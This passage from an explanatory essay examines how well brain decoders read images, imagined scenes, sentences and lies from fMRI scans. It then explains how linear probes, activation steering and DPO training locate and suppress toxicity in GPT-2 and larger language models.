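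The critics traced the difference partly to the photographs. They mapped the CLIP text features of the Natural Scenes Dataset and found only about 40 clusters, most of which could be described by a single word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The training and test photographs fell into the same clusters. For a typical test photograph, the critics could find training photographs with much the same subject and layout.

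A decoder could therefore do well by recognising the cluster and letting the generator draw a typical member. To test this, Shirakawa and colleagues removed one cluster at a time from the training data, such as all the skiing pictures, and decoded scans of people looking at pictures from that cluster. The predicted features shifted towards those of other clusters, and the decoder often failed to identify the right cluster even once. It did far better in a control with the same number of training pictures but no missing cluster.

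Even when the critics removed nothing, the predicted CLIP features were almost never closer to the features of the true test picture than to those of any of the 8,859 training pictures. Some of the VGG features that iCNN uses did moderately well on the same test.

They explain the failure with a property of linear regression. If $y_i$ are the features of the training pictures, the prediction for a new scan $x$ is always

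$$\hat y(x) = \sum_{i} m_i(x)\, y_i,$$

a weighted sum of features from the training set. The scan affects only the weights $m_i$. If the training pictures form a few tight clusters, these sums cannot leave the small part of feature space that the clusters span. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse, and they expect that more flexible networks can suffer from it too. In simulations, a decoder trained on few clusters never identified a new one, even with plenty of training samples. With enough different clusters it identified new ones as well as old ones, and the number required grew only in proportion to the number of feature dimensions. What a decoder needs is variety, so 10,000 more photographs of giraffes and tennis players would not help much.

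#### Convincing pictures from scrambled scans

Takagi and Nishimoto generated five images for each scan and presented the one most similar to the true picture. Shirakawa and colleagues still obtained convincing matches with this procedure after shuffling each voxel's values across the test scans, which destroyed any information about which picture the person had seen.

This is possible because choosing the best of five images requires knowing the true picture. The choice can add up to $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits of information about that picture, and naming one of 40 equally common clusters takes only 5.3 bits. Brain-Diffuser did not select images this way, so the objection does not apply to its results.

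The critics also bypassed the scans and gave each generator the true features of the target picture, which shows the best a method could do if its translator made no mistakes. The newer methods still produced a different picture with a similar meaning, whereas iCNN came close to the original. Better brain scans would not fix this, because the loss occurs in the generator, after the scan has been decoded.

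Shirakawa and colleagues think people are fooled because realism used to be good evidence of accuracy. Let $R$ mean that a reconstruction looks realistic and $T$ that it is true to what the person saw. Then

$$p(T \mid R) = \frac{p(R \mid T)\, p(T)}{p(R)}.$$

Suppose one reconstruction in ten is accurate and all the accurate ones look realistic. If 12 per cent of all reconstructions look realistic, a realistic one has an 83 per cent chance of being accurate. If the generator makes every output look realistic, that chance is 10 per cent, the same as before anyone looked at the picture. The same reasoning applies to any fluent generator, including one that produces sentences about a network's activations.

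The comparison between the datasets has two weaknesses. Deeprecon has roughly 8,000 scans per person and the Natural Scenes Dataset has 30,000, so the newer methods may have failed partly because they had less training data. Some of the critics had also helped develop iCNN using Deeprecon. The experiment with missing clusters is the strongest part of the critique. It avoids both problems by staying within one dataset and keeping the amount of training data equal.

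### How a high score can hide wrong details

Two-way identification is easy when the two pictures show different kinds of things. Shirakawa and colleagues calculated what a decoder would score if it could tell categories apart but had to guess between pictures of the same category. With $k$ equally common categories, and a probability $q$ of choosing correctly between pictures from different ones, the expected score is

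$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{k}\cdot 0.5 + \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right) q.$$

If the decoder never confuses categories, $q$ is 1. It then scores 75 per cent with only two categories and 98.75 per cent with 40. A system that recognised nothing except "giraffe" or "tennis" could thus beat Brain-IT's CLIP score of 96.4 per cent, without getting the number of giraffes or the colour of a shirt right. (The clusters in the real dataset are not equally large, so the exact figure would differ.)

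Brain-IT recovers more than the category. Beliy and colleagues acknowledge that two-way scores make the problem look nearly solved, and they also tested whether a reconstruction's CLIP features could identify the right photograph among 1,000. For one participant, the features did so in 39.3 per cent of cases, compared with 23.8 per cent for MindEye2. If the 1,000 photographs fell evenly into 40 categories, a decoder that recovered only the category would leave 25 candidates, and a random choice among them would be right 4 per cent of the time.

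An accuracy of 39.3 per cent among 1,000 candidates conveys about 3 bits by the formula in the previous section. The much simpler voxel models of 2008 conveyed about 7.5 bits with a list of the same length. Those models had the advantage of using heavily averaged scans and not first turning them into pictures. Still, a reconstruction that looks like a photograph may contain less information about what the person saw than a choice from a list.

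Researchers have since proposed tests that are harder to pass by getting only the category right. *Multigranular Evaluation for Brain Visual Decoding* (2025) separately scores objects, their attributes and the relations between them, and finds differences between methods that the usual scores miss. *From "What-If" to "What-Is"* (2026) tests the decoded features before the generator turns them into a picture. One of its tests checks whether the features match a correct description better than a description with a small but important error.

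### Concepts missing from the training data

Some newer methods reconstruct pictures for people whose scans were not in the training data. *ZEBRA* (2025) does this by separating what is common to all brains from what is particular to one. *The Pictorial Cortex* (2026) reports slightly less accurate results for new people than for people in the training data. This is useful progress, but the critique concerns new content, and a decoder that works on a new person's brain can still be limited to the kinds of pictures it was trained on.

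Better recordings would reduce the need for a strong prior. Bauer, Margrie and Clopath (2026), in *Movie reconstruction from mouse visual cortex activity*, recorded individual neurons in mice, using a method that nobody can use through a human skull. They then adjusted a video until an encoding model predicted the measured activity from it. Their reconstructions of ten-second films had a pixel correlation of 0.57 with the originals.

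Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, removed every photograph containing a broad concept, such as animals, from one person's training data and tested the decoder on photographs that contained it. They repeated this for 12 concepts and four people. Besides the usual scores, they measured object recall by running an object detector on the reconstructions. If the original shows a zebra, the reconstruction counts as correct only if the detector finds a zebra in it.

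To remedy this, they tried adding predicted scans of this person viewing the concept to the decoder's training data. The predictions came from an encoding model that had no real scans of the person viewing that concept.

| Decoder | CLIP score, concept included | CLIP score, concept removed | Object recall, included | Object recall, removed | Object recall, removed, with predicted scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
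| Brain-Diffuser | 91.7% | 82.5% | 33.0% | 7.3% | 27.3% |
| MindEye2 | 93.0% | 83.5% | 44.3% | 9.6% | 28.8% |
| Brain-IT | 95.0% | 91.9% | 49.5% | 31.2% | 38.6% |

These results support the critique. MindEye2 lost nearly four fifths of its object recall and still had a CLIP score of 83.5 per cent. Brain-IT did much better, so the weakness isn't equally severe in every design. For both models, the other participants' scans still included the concept, but this did not close the gap. Even with nothing removed, Brain-IT's reconstructions contained the right object only about half the time.

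The predicted scans helped all three decoders, and more training data alone does not explain the improvement. In one participant, pairing photographs of the concept with the correct predicted scans closed 64 per cent of the gap in object recall. Pairing them with the wrong predicted scans closed 12 per cent, and using predicted scans for photographs without the concept closed only 2 per cent.

Kim and colleagues explain the benefit by the fact that an encoding model works from a picture's features to voxels. A pretrained network can compute those features for a zebra as easily as for a chair, so the model only has to learn how features relate to voxels. A decoder has to learn which voxel patterns correspond to zebra features, and it has no examples if nobody was scanned while looking at zebras. The voxel models of 2008 could handle new photographs because they also worked from features to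 voxels.

Real scans of the concept still worked better than predicted ones. The remedy also requires pictures of the concept in the training set, so a decoder must be retrained to handle anything those pictures did not cover. This would seriously limit any attempt to extend the method to beliefs, since the beliefs most worth detecting may be ones nobody thought to include.

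## Decoding imagined scenes, sentences and lies from brain scans

In nearly all the experiments so far, the decoded content came from a screen. Most thoughts don't, so a decoder meant to read minds must also work on content that people generate themselves.

The easiest way to test this is to train a decoder on things people see and then apply it to things they imagine. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of research on decoding mental images, describes an early attempt by Leila Reddy and colleagues in 2010. They used four categories of object, so guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time. Classifiers trained and tested on seen objects were right 67 per cent of the time, and those trained and tested on imagined objects 50 per cent. Training on one and testing on the other gave 47 and 52 per cent, depending on the direction. So seeing a thing and imagining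 it produce similar patterns of brain activity, at least in the later visual areas. In the early visual areas, classifiers beat chance only when they were both trained and tested on seen objects.

### Imagined pictures

Brain activity during imagery is weaker relative to noise than activity during seeing. It also varies along fewer dimensions, which makes the patterns for different images harder to tell apart. And it carries less detail about where things are in the picture. In *MIRAGE*, Kneeland, Torrico Villanueva and colleagues (2026) tried to build a decoder that works despite these limits. They tested it on NSD-Imagery, an extra scanning session with the eight people from the Natural Scenes Dataset.

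Before the session, the participants memorised a letter for each of 18 items. Six were simple shapes (bars at four angles and two crosses), six were pictures (five photographs and a painting), and six were single words such as "stripes", "mammal" and "banana". In the scanner, they saw a letter and an empty frame for three seconds and had to picture the item inside the frame as vividly as they could. In separate runs, they looked at the actual shapes and pictures.

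All the decoders in the comparison were trained only on scans of people looking at photographs. To score them, Kneeland and colleagues showed 500 human raters a true picture and two reconstructions, one from the matching scan and one from a scan for another item of the same type. The raters chose the reconstruction that looked more like the true picture, so guessing would be right half the time. For the single words, which have no true picture, the raters compared the reconstructions with the word.

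| Decoder | Shapes, seen | Shapes, imagined | Pictures, seen | Pictures, imagined | Words, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 80.8% | 73.9% | 87.7% | 83.2% | 77.7% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 71.8% | 68.2% | 88.5% | 82.7% | 71.0% |
| iCNN | 75.9% | 66.8% | 73.2% | 70.0% | 61.6% |
| MindEye2 | 75.5% | 50.2% | 90.6% | 64.8% | 55.7% |

MindEye2 was the best of these decoders at seen pictures but the worst at imagined ones, and it did no better than chance on imagined shapes. Progress on seen pictures is therefore poor evidence of progress on imagined ones.

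Kneeland and colleagues removed or replaced parts of MIRAGE to find out what made the difference. One important part is the translator, which is a plain linear regression where MindEye2 has a more flexible network. For each feature $y$ of a picture, it finds the voxel weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\lVert Xw + b - y\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where each row of $X$ is one scan. The second term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. If every voxel has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the noise in the predicted feature has variance $\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$, so smaller weights let less noise through. This matters more during imagery, when the signal shrinks but the noise doesn't. Kneeland and colleagues set $\lambda$ at 100,000 after trying out values on the imagery scans of the four participants they did not use in the test.

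They also guided the image generator with a description of the picture made of 768 numbers, instead of the more than 400,000 that MindEye2 uses. They then added features of a written caption, and captions averaging 34 words worked better than the usual ten. Text may help because imagery resembles seeing most closely in the later visual areas, and language-based features predict activity in those areas well.

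MIRAGE produces 16 candidate pictures and keeps the one closest to a further set of features decoded from the scan. Unlike the best-of-five selection that Shirakawa and colleagues criticised, this does not require knowing the true picture. But the paper's showcase examples are the outputs that scored best against the true pictures, so they look better than a typical result. On average, MIRAGE's pixel correlation falls from 0.221 for seen items to 0.104 for imagined ones. The method does better with surfers, which are common in the training photographs, than with birds, which are rare. It reproduces the general layout of the bars and crosses but fills them in with seemingly random objects.

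Both reconstructions come from the same generator, so the raters could not pick the right one just because it looked realistic. But the six pictures differ greatly, so recovering only the category could again be enough for a high score.

### What was in the person's head

When MIRAGE decoded scans of people imagining "mammal", one of the results was a cat. Raters could accept this as a good match, but nobody knows whether the person was picturing a cat. Zhang and colleagues call this the proxy gap. Let $\hat I$ be the reconstruction, $I_c$ the picture the person was told to imagine and $s$ what they really imagined. For any measure of distance $d$,

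$$\left| d(\hat I, I_c) - d(\hat I, s)\right| \le d(I_c, s).$$

Researchers can calculate $d(\hat I, I_c)$, the distance between the reconstruction and the assigned picture, but they want $d(\hat I, s)$, the distance between the reconstruction and the imagined picture. The two can differ by as much as the distance between the assigned picture and the imagined one, which nobody can measure. Averaging over more scans would not remove a consistent error, such as picturing the surfer facing the wrong way every time.

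In the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, every reconstruction scored against an image was of a picture the person had memorised. No one had yet scored a reconstruction of something the person made up. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking participants to imagine new combinations of familiar parts, such as a red circle above a blue square, because researchers can draw the correct image without showing it to the participant. The data are also limited, since the main reconstruction scores come from two datasets with eleven participants between them. Newer collections such as *AVID* (2026), which covers mental images prompted by sounds, should help.

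Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment on people with aphantasia, who cannot form mental images at will. Researchers used activity in V1 to decode what these people were trying to imagine, about as accurately as they did for other people. Decoders trained on brain activity recorded while people looked at images worked only for the people without aphantasia. A decoder can thus find a signal related to an image when the person reports no image. From their review of the field, Zhang and colleagues conclude that reconstructions of mental images are not suitable as evidence of what someone remembers or intends.

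Dreams are even harder to check. According to *Reporting dream experience*, in 2013 Tomoyasu Horikawa and colleagues had three people fall asleep in a scanner and collected about 200 reports of what they had seen as they drifted off. The researchers found photographs on the internet of the objects and scenes in the reports and showed them to the same people while they were awake. *Hierarchical Neural Representation of Dreamed Objects Revealed by Brain Decoding* reports that classifiers trained on the waking scans could then predict from the sleeping scans which categories appeared in the dreams.

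In 1966, the psychologists Calvin Hall and Robert Van de Castle hoped that instruments would one day show dreams directly and make dream reports unnecessary. The 2013 experiment still needed the reports, first to choose which categories to look for and then to check the decoder's accuracy.

### Turning scans into sentences

In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published a decoder that produces continuous text from fMRI scans. fMRI seems poorly suited to language because people hear several words a second, and a single scan mixes the responses to as many as 20 words. Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model* describes how the team built the decoder.

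Three people each listened to 16 hours of podcasts and radio stories in the scanner. For each person, the researchers trained an encoding model that predicts the activity of every voxel from the meaning of the words. They used GPT-1, a 2018 language model and early ancestor of the ones behind ChatGPT, to turn the words into numerical features. To decode a new scan, the system repeats three steps:

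1. GPT-1 proposes likely continuations of the text decoded so far.
2. The encoding model predicts the brain activity that each candidate text should produce.
3. The system keeps the candidates whose predictions best match the scan, and the next round extends them.

This is close to how Kay and colleagues identified photographs in 2008, except that a language model, GPT-1, generates the list of candidates, which changes every few words. GPT-1 provides the prior in Bayes' rule. The system therefore doesn't have to test every possible string of English words, and its output reads like English even when the match is poor.

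UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023) reports that the decoder's text closely matches the meaning of the original about half the time. A more often quoted figure is that the decoder did better than chance at 72 to 82 per cent of the time points in a story. At those points, the decoded text was closer to the real text than chance would predict, which may require only a vague resemblance. The figure is not the percentage of words or ideas that the decoder got right.

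When a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet". The decoder kept the topic and the negation but changed the person and the claim, since someone without a licence may have been taking lessons for months. It also cannot recover names of people and places, and it often gets pronouns wrong. "It doesn't know who is doing what to whom," Huth said, according to Science News' *Neuroscientists decoded people’s thoughts using brain scans*. This flaw is tolerable for following a story but would be serious for reading beliefs, because believing that Anna cheated Ben is quite different from believing that Ben cheated Anna.

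The researchers also asked participants to imagine telling one of five short stories. The decoder was less accurate on these than on stories participants heard, but NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) reports that the team could tell from its output which story the person was imagining. Correctly identifying one of five stories conveys 2.3 bits, for about a minute of imagined speech. The decoder could also describe some of the events in silent films, although it was trained only on spoken stories. Huth took this to mean that the decoder picks up something more abstract than language.

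#### From one person to another

A decoder trained on one person produced gibberish when the researchers applied it to another, so it seemed that nobody's brain activity could be decoded unless they had first spent many hours listening attentively in a scanner. A participant who no longer wants to cooperate can also ruin the output by thinking about something else.

The first of these protections has since become weaker. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, had three people listen to the same stories and watch the same silent films. They then trained linear models, together called a converter, to predict the activity of each voxel in one brain from the voxels in another. This let them map a new person's brain activity onto that of someone for whom they already had a decoder.

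They measured success by how far the similarity between decoded and real text exceeded the chance level, in standard deviations. A decoder trained on ten hours of the person's own scans reached 15.3. The converted scans reached 9.2 when the researchers had fitted the converter to 70 minutes of stories, and 8.3 when they had fitted it to 70 minutes of silent films. (These numbers show how clearly the output beats chance, so 9.2 against 15.3 does not mean that the decoder recovers 60 per cent as much of the story.)

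By 2025, the decoder could be adapted to a new person after about an hour of watching silent films (Airhart, 2025, *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia*). People with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, may be unable to follow 16 hours of podcasts. In *Mapping and decoding semantic representations in aphasia after stroke*, Tang, Millanski and colleagues (2025) transferred decoders to two patients and recovered the gist of films the patients watched and stories they heard.

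The new person still has to lie still and pay attention. But Tang and Huth point out that people may not realise what their scans make possible. Someone who agrees to watch an hour of cartoons in a scanner also supplies the data needed to decode the stories they hear. Differences between brains remain a serious obstacle, and *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) describes it as unclear how best to train decoders that account for them.

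### Captions for videos and memories

In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) used brain scans of six people who watched short silent videos and later recalled some of them. He trained linear decoders to predict, from whole-brain activity, the features that a language model computes from a caption of the video. To turn the decoded features into text, a program starts with a meaningless placeholder and revises it over 100 rounds. In each round, the program blanks out some words or inserts new blanks, a second language model fills them in, and the program keeps the versions whose features are closest to those decoded from the scan.

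The resulting descriptions identified the right video among 100 about half the time, compared with 1 per cent for guessing. For recalled videos, accuracy reached nearly 40 per cent in the best participants, according to Particle.news' *Mind-Captioning Study Turns fMRI Signals Into Coherent Text Descriptions*. These scores correspond to about 2.3 and 1.7 bits per video by the formula used earlier for photographs. Both scores came from scans averaged over five repetitions, and the participants knew which video they were meant to recall.

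Horikawa also tested whether the descriptions capture relations, such as whether a bird eats a snake or a snake eats a bird. They do to some extent, because shuffling the words of a description, or only its nouns, made it harder to pick out the right video. The shuffled words still worked fairly well, so much of the accuracy comes from naming the right things.

In another check, the original descriptions matched the features decoded from the brain better than shuffled versions of the same words did. But the search had selected each description for that match, which weakens this evidence. A more convincing control used decoders trained on captions with scrambled word order. The resulting descriptions were incoherent strings of words, so the language model does not impose a sensible order on whatever it is given.

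This goes further than the 2023 decoder's trouble with pronouns would suggest, at least for visible events. However, videos in which birds eat snakes are much more common than the reverse, so a decoder can often get the relation right by learning what usually happens. On the project's web page, *Mind Captioning*, Horikawa says that researchers need to test contrasting cases before concluding that the brain activity carries such combinations. He has tested only deliberate recall, not dreams or a wandering mind.

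### Lie detection

A lie detector has to tell whether a person believes a statement, which none of these decoders are designed to do. This makes it the closest human counterpart to what Karnofsky called basic mind-reading. It does not have to identify the statement, because the examiner asks the question.

In an early laboratory study from 2005, Andrew Kozel and colleagues had volunteers take a ring or a watch in a mock theft, then deny taking either. Using scans made during questioning, they correctly identified which object 28 of 31 new participants had taken. Companies soon began selling fMRI lie detection.

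But these volunteers lied about something trivial because the researchers had told them to, and all of them had taken something. In 2009, Kozel and colleagues tried a more realistic set-up in which only some participants had committed a staged act of sabotage. The test identified all the guilty participants but cleared only a third of the innocent. Suppose an employer used such a test on 100 people, ten of whom were guilty. It would flag all ten, along with 60 innocent people, so one in seven of those flagged would be guilty.

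In 2010, Lorne Semrau, a Tennessee psychologist accused of health care fraud, offered an American court brain scans by the company Cephos as evidence of his honesty. When the first scan for one of two sets of questions indicated deception, Cephos repeated it and got the opposite result. The company's founder conceded that the method could not show whether any particular answer was true. The court excluded the evidence, partly because nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2012.

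One likely reason for the gap is that the scans do not pick up a signal specific to lying. Lying often takes more effort and self-control than telling the truth, and the brain regions that become more active during lying are also more active during other demanding tasks. An innocent person who is anxious about a question, or who has to think hard about it, may show much the same pattern.

### Beliefs that are not in use

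The imagery and language decoders recover the theme, and sometimes the gist, of what a person is seeing, hearing or deliberately imagining at the time of the scan. Someone listening to a story about a driving test still believes that Paris is in France, but no decoder has recovered a belief like this while the person was thinking about something else. The Dallas Morning News' *A 'brain decoder' can read minds. But how good is it?* (2023) similarly reports that the Texas decoder cannot scan a person's memories.

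Neuroscientists think the brain stores long-term knowledge largely in the strengths of the connections between neurons. Even a better fMRI scanner may therefore be unable to detect a belief that plays no part in the brain's current activity. Researchers would also have no data for fitting an encoding model to such a belief, because they train these models by pairing scans with whatever is on the person's mind.

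Researchers have used a brain scanner to learn what someone knows by asking him questions. Scientific American mentions that in 2010, scientists asked yes-or-no questions of a man who could not control his body and seemed to be unconscious. He answered some of them by imagining a game of tennis for one answer and walking around his home for the other. The researchers only had to distinguish two kinds of imagery in the scans, because the man himself understood the question, remembered the answer and chose to give it.

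## Locating toxicity in a language model with labelled examples

A linear probe, a common tool for decoding language models, computes the same kind of weighted sum that Kamitani and Tong used to tell which stripes a person was watching. Toxicity, meaning insults, slurs, threats and obscenity, is a convenient concept to probe for because large collections of labelled comments already exist, and it is fairly easy to check whether a change to the activations makes the output more or less toxic.

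To train the probe, a researcher runs toxic and harmless texts through the model and records the activation $h$ at one layer. A text has one activation for each token, so the researcher averages them or keeps only the last. The probe then calculates

$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$, known as the sigmoid, turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the text is toxic.

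The weights start at zero, so every text begins with $p = 0.5$. Let $y_i$ be 1 if text $i$ has the label "toxic" and 0 if it has the label "harmless". Each round of fitting then changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \eta\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,h_i,$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. If a toxic text scores too low, the update adds some of its activation to $w$. If a harmless text scores too high, the update subtracts some.

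With equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts, the first step of the fitting is exactly in the direction of the difference between the average toxic activation and the average harmless one. Some researchers skip the fitting and use this difference directly. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes such a test on Pythia-1B, a small open language model, with 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic prompts. As the multiple of the difference added to the model's activations increased from −5 to 5, the toxicity of its output rose steadily from 0.47 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1.

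Suppose each activation has only three numbers, and fitting has produced $w = (2, -1, 0)$ and $b = -1$.

| Text | Activation $h$ | $w\cdot h + b$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are an idiot | (2, 0, 1) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Thanks for your help | (0, 1, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |
| The meeting is at noon | (0, 0, 3) | −1 | 0.27 |
| Don't call her an idiot | (1.5, 0.5, 2) | 1.5 | 0.82 |

The probe gets the first three texts right but wrongly labels the last one toxic, when that text actually objects to an insult. The third number has no effect on the score because its weight is zero. One can picture $w$ as an arrow in the space of activations. Moving an activation along the arrow raises the score, while moving it at right angles to the arrow leaves the score unchanged. This is why researchers call $w$ a direction for toxicity.

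### Why a weighted sum is often enough

A language model puts its input through many nonlinear steps, so it isn't obvious why a weighted sum of one layer's activations should separate toxic from harmless text. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions in the space of activations. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 papers from 2025 alone that use the term, and they think many use it too loosely.

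The strong version of the hypothesis covers every feature a network uses. It is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version covers only some features, so finding a feature that doesn't fit can't refute it.

Whether a probe works can also depend on how researchers define the concept. The survey cites experiments on a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent reached 99 per cent. The first probes did poorly because they used the wrong categories, even though the network encoded the board position.

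Lee, Canby and colleagues therefore propose that every claim of this kind should name a model, a layer, a feature and a collection of texts $D$. The feature is linearly represented there if some weights $W$ and constant $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\,\ell\big(W h(x)+b,\; y(x)\big)\big]\le \varepsilon,$$

which means that the average error $\ell$ in predicting the label $y$ stays within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ chosen in advance. Whether the model uses the representation is, for them as for Kriegeskorte and Douglas, a separate claim. A probe that detects toxicity in one model's last layer, on comments from one website, thus supports a much narrower statement than "language models represent toxicity as a direction".

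Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that probes work because of how transformers are built. The parts of a transformer exchange information largely through weighted sums. In its last step, for example, the model scores each possible next token $t$ with a weighted sum of the activation's entries, where a stored vector $e_t$ supplies the weights. If the model extracts a feature through such a sum, the feature must affect the sum in the same way in every context, so it must lie along a fixed set of directions.

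To test this, they trained a small transformer on a kind of division with remainders and replaced the last step with a nonlinear network. In some runs the model got about 95 per cent of new problems right, while a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20 per cent. In other runs the model happened to arrange the numbers in a regular circular pattern, and the probe succeeded. So the linear last step seems to be part of what makes ordinary models readable with linear probes. But their theorem assumes that the model extracts the feature through a weighted sum, and experiments would have to show whether this is true of toxicity.

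### The toxic vectors in GPT-2

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied toxicity in GPT-2 medium, a 2019 language model that is tiny by today's standards. They trained a probe on nine tenths of a set of 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and tested it on the rest. For each comment, the probe received the last layer's activation, a list of 1,024 numbers, averaged over all tokens.

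The probe classified 94 per cent of the held-out comments correctly. This figure is hard to judge without knowing what share of the comments were toxic. If nine in ten were harmless, a probe that labelled every comment harmless would score 90 per cent.

They then looked for the parts of GPT-2 that push activations in the probe's direction. Each of the model's 24 layers contains 4,096 units, and each unit has two fixed vectors, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. When an activation $x$ arrives, the unit adds

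$$m_i\,v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i\cdot x),$$

to it. The function $g$ is close to zero for negative inputs and grows for positive ones. The key therefore determines how strongly the unit responds, and the value determines what it contributes. Lee and colleagues compared all 98,304 value vectors with the probe by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(v_i, w)=\frac{v_i\cdot w}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert},$$

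which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They kept the 128 most similar ones.

To find out what these vectors do, they calculated which words each one makes more likely. Adding $m_i v_i$ to the activation multiplies the relative probability of word $t$ by $\exp(m_i\, e_t\cdot v_i)$, so the words with the largest $e_t\cdot v_i$ gain the most. For one vector in layer 19, these were mainly obscenities, along with "garbage" and "trash". A vector in layer 12 promoted "delusional", "hypocritical", "arrogant" and "nonsense", and one in layer 16 promoted "disgrace", "shameful", "coward" and "unacceptable". The labels only distinguished toxic from non-toxic, but the vectors seemed to correspond to different kinds of toxicity. People also use some of these words to condemn abuse.

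The next step was an intervention. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-2 1,199 prompts selected for provoking extremely toxic continuations, and subtracted a multiple of the probe's vector from the last layer's activation as the model wrote:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h - \alpha w.$$

In the three-number example, subtracting $w$ once from the activation of "You are an idiot" gives (0, 1, 1), which is the activation of "Thanks for your help". In GPT-2, subtraction lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245. Subtracting only the layer 19 vector lowered it to 0.305. Before subtraction, the model's most likely continuation of "You are such a piece of" was an obscenity, and afterwards it was "work". The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose slightly, from 21.7 to between 23 and 24.

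So the direction affects what the model writes, but much of the effect could come from making a few dozen swear words less likely, as a word filter would. At the last layer, subtracting $\alpha w$ lowers the score of each word by roughly $\alpha\, e_t\cdot w$, and the words with the highest $e_t\cdot w$ are obscenities. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model has a concept of toxicity.

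### Training against toxicity

Lee and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens inside a model when developers train it to be less toxic. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which works with pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one not. For a preferred continuation $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_0(y_+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_0(y_-)}\right),$$

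where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the probability under the original model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training discourages large departures from the original. The quantity shrinks as the preferred continuation gains probability relative to the rejected one.

The researchers made 24,576 pairs of continuations from Wikipedia sentences. Each pair had a preferred continuation, which GPT-2 wrote normally, and a toxic one, which it wrote while being steered with the probe. The training data therefore also depended on what the probe classified as toxic. After training, the toxicity score on the 1,199 prompts was 0.208.

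The weights had barely changed. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the toxic value vectors were practically the same, but their units responded less strongly. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the activation, which Lee and colleagues call an offset, and the shifted activation no longer matched the keys of the toxic units. For example, a unit with key (1, −1, 0) responds to the activation (2, 1, 0), because the sum of products is 1. If earlier layers shift the activation by (−1, 0.5, 0), the sum becomes −0.5 and the unit barely responds, although its key and value have not changed.

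On this account, DPO bypasses the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it. Lee and colleagues supported this by editing the trained model to bring the toxic behaviour back. *MetaSteer* (2026) similarly describes DPO as roughly adding one fixed vector to the activations, and points out that a fixed vector cannot produce behaviour that varies with the context.

A researcher who searched the two versions of GPT-2 for toxic vectors would find the same ones in both, although one version writes far less toxic text. The stored vectors show what the model could write, but predicting what it will write from its internals also requires knowing which units respond.

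### How much the toxic vectors explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) disputed the explanation later the same year in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* Andrew Lee, the first author of the GPT-2 study, is also an author of this one. They repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. Then, in each model as it was before DPO, they changed only the 256 units whose value vectors were most similar to the toxicity probe, setting them to their average strengths after DPO. If DPO works by making these units less active, this change alone should remove most of the toxicity.

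| Model | Toxicity before | With 256 toxic units changed | After DPO | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

(The GPT-2 scores differ from those in the earlier study partly because Yang and colleagues used a different program to measure toxicity.)

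The toxic units account for less than a quarter of the effect in GPT-2 and almost none of it in Llama and Gemma. Yang and colleagues found the rest spread across the whole network. Each unit contributes $m_i\, v_i\cdot w/\lVert w\rVert$ to the activation's component along the toxicity direction. DPO lowered this contribution in 52 to 58 per cent of all units and raised it in the others. Most of the changes were small, but together they reduced the component.

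The units whose contribution decreased fall into four groups, because the value vector can point towards or away from toxicity and the strength $m_i$ can be positive or negative before training. DPO reduced the strength of those whose value vector points towards toxicity and increased the strength of those whose vector points away. The GPT-2 study considered only units with a toxic value vector and a positive strength.

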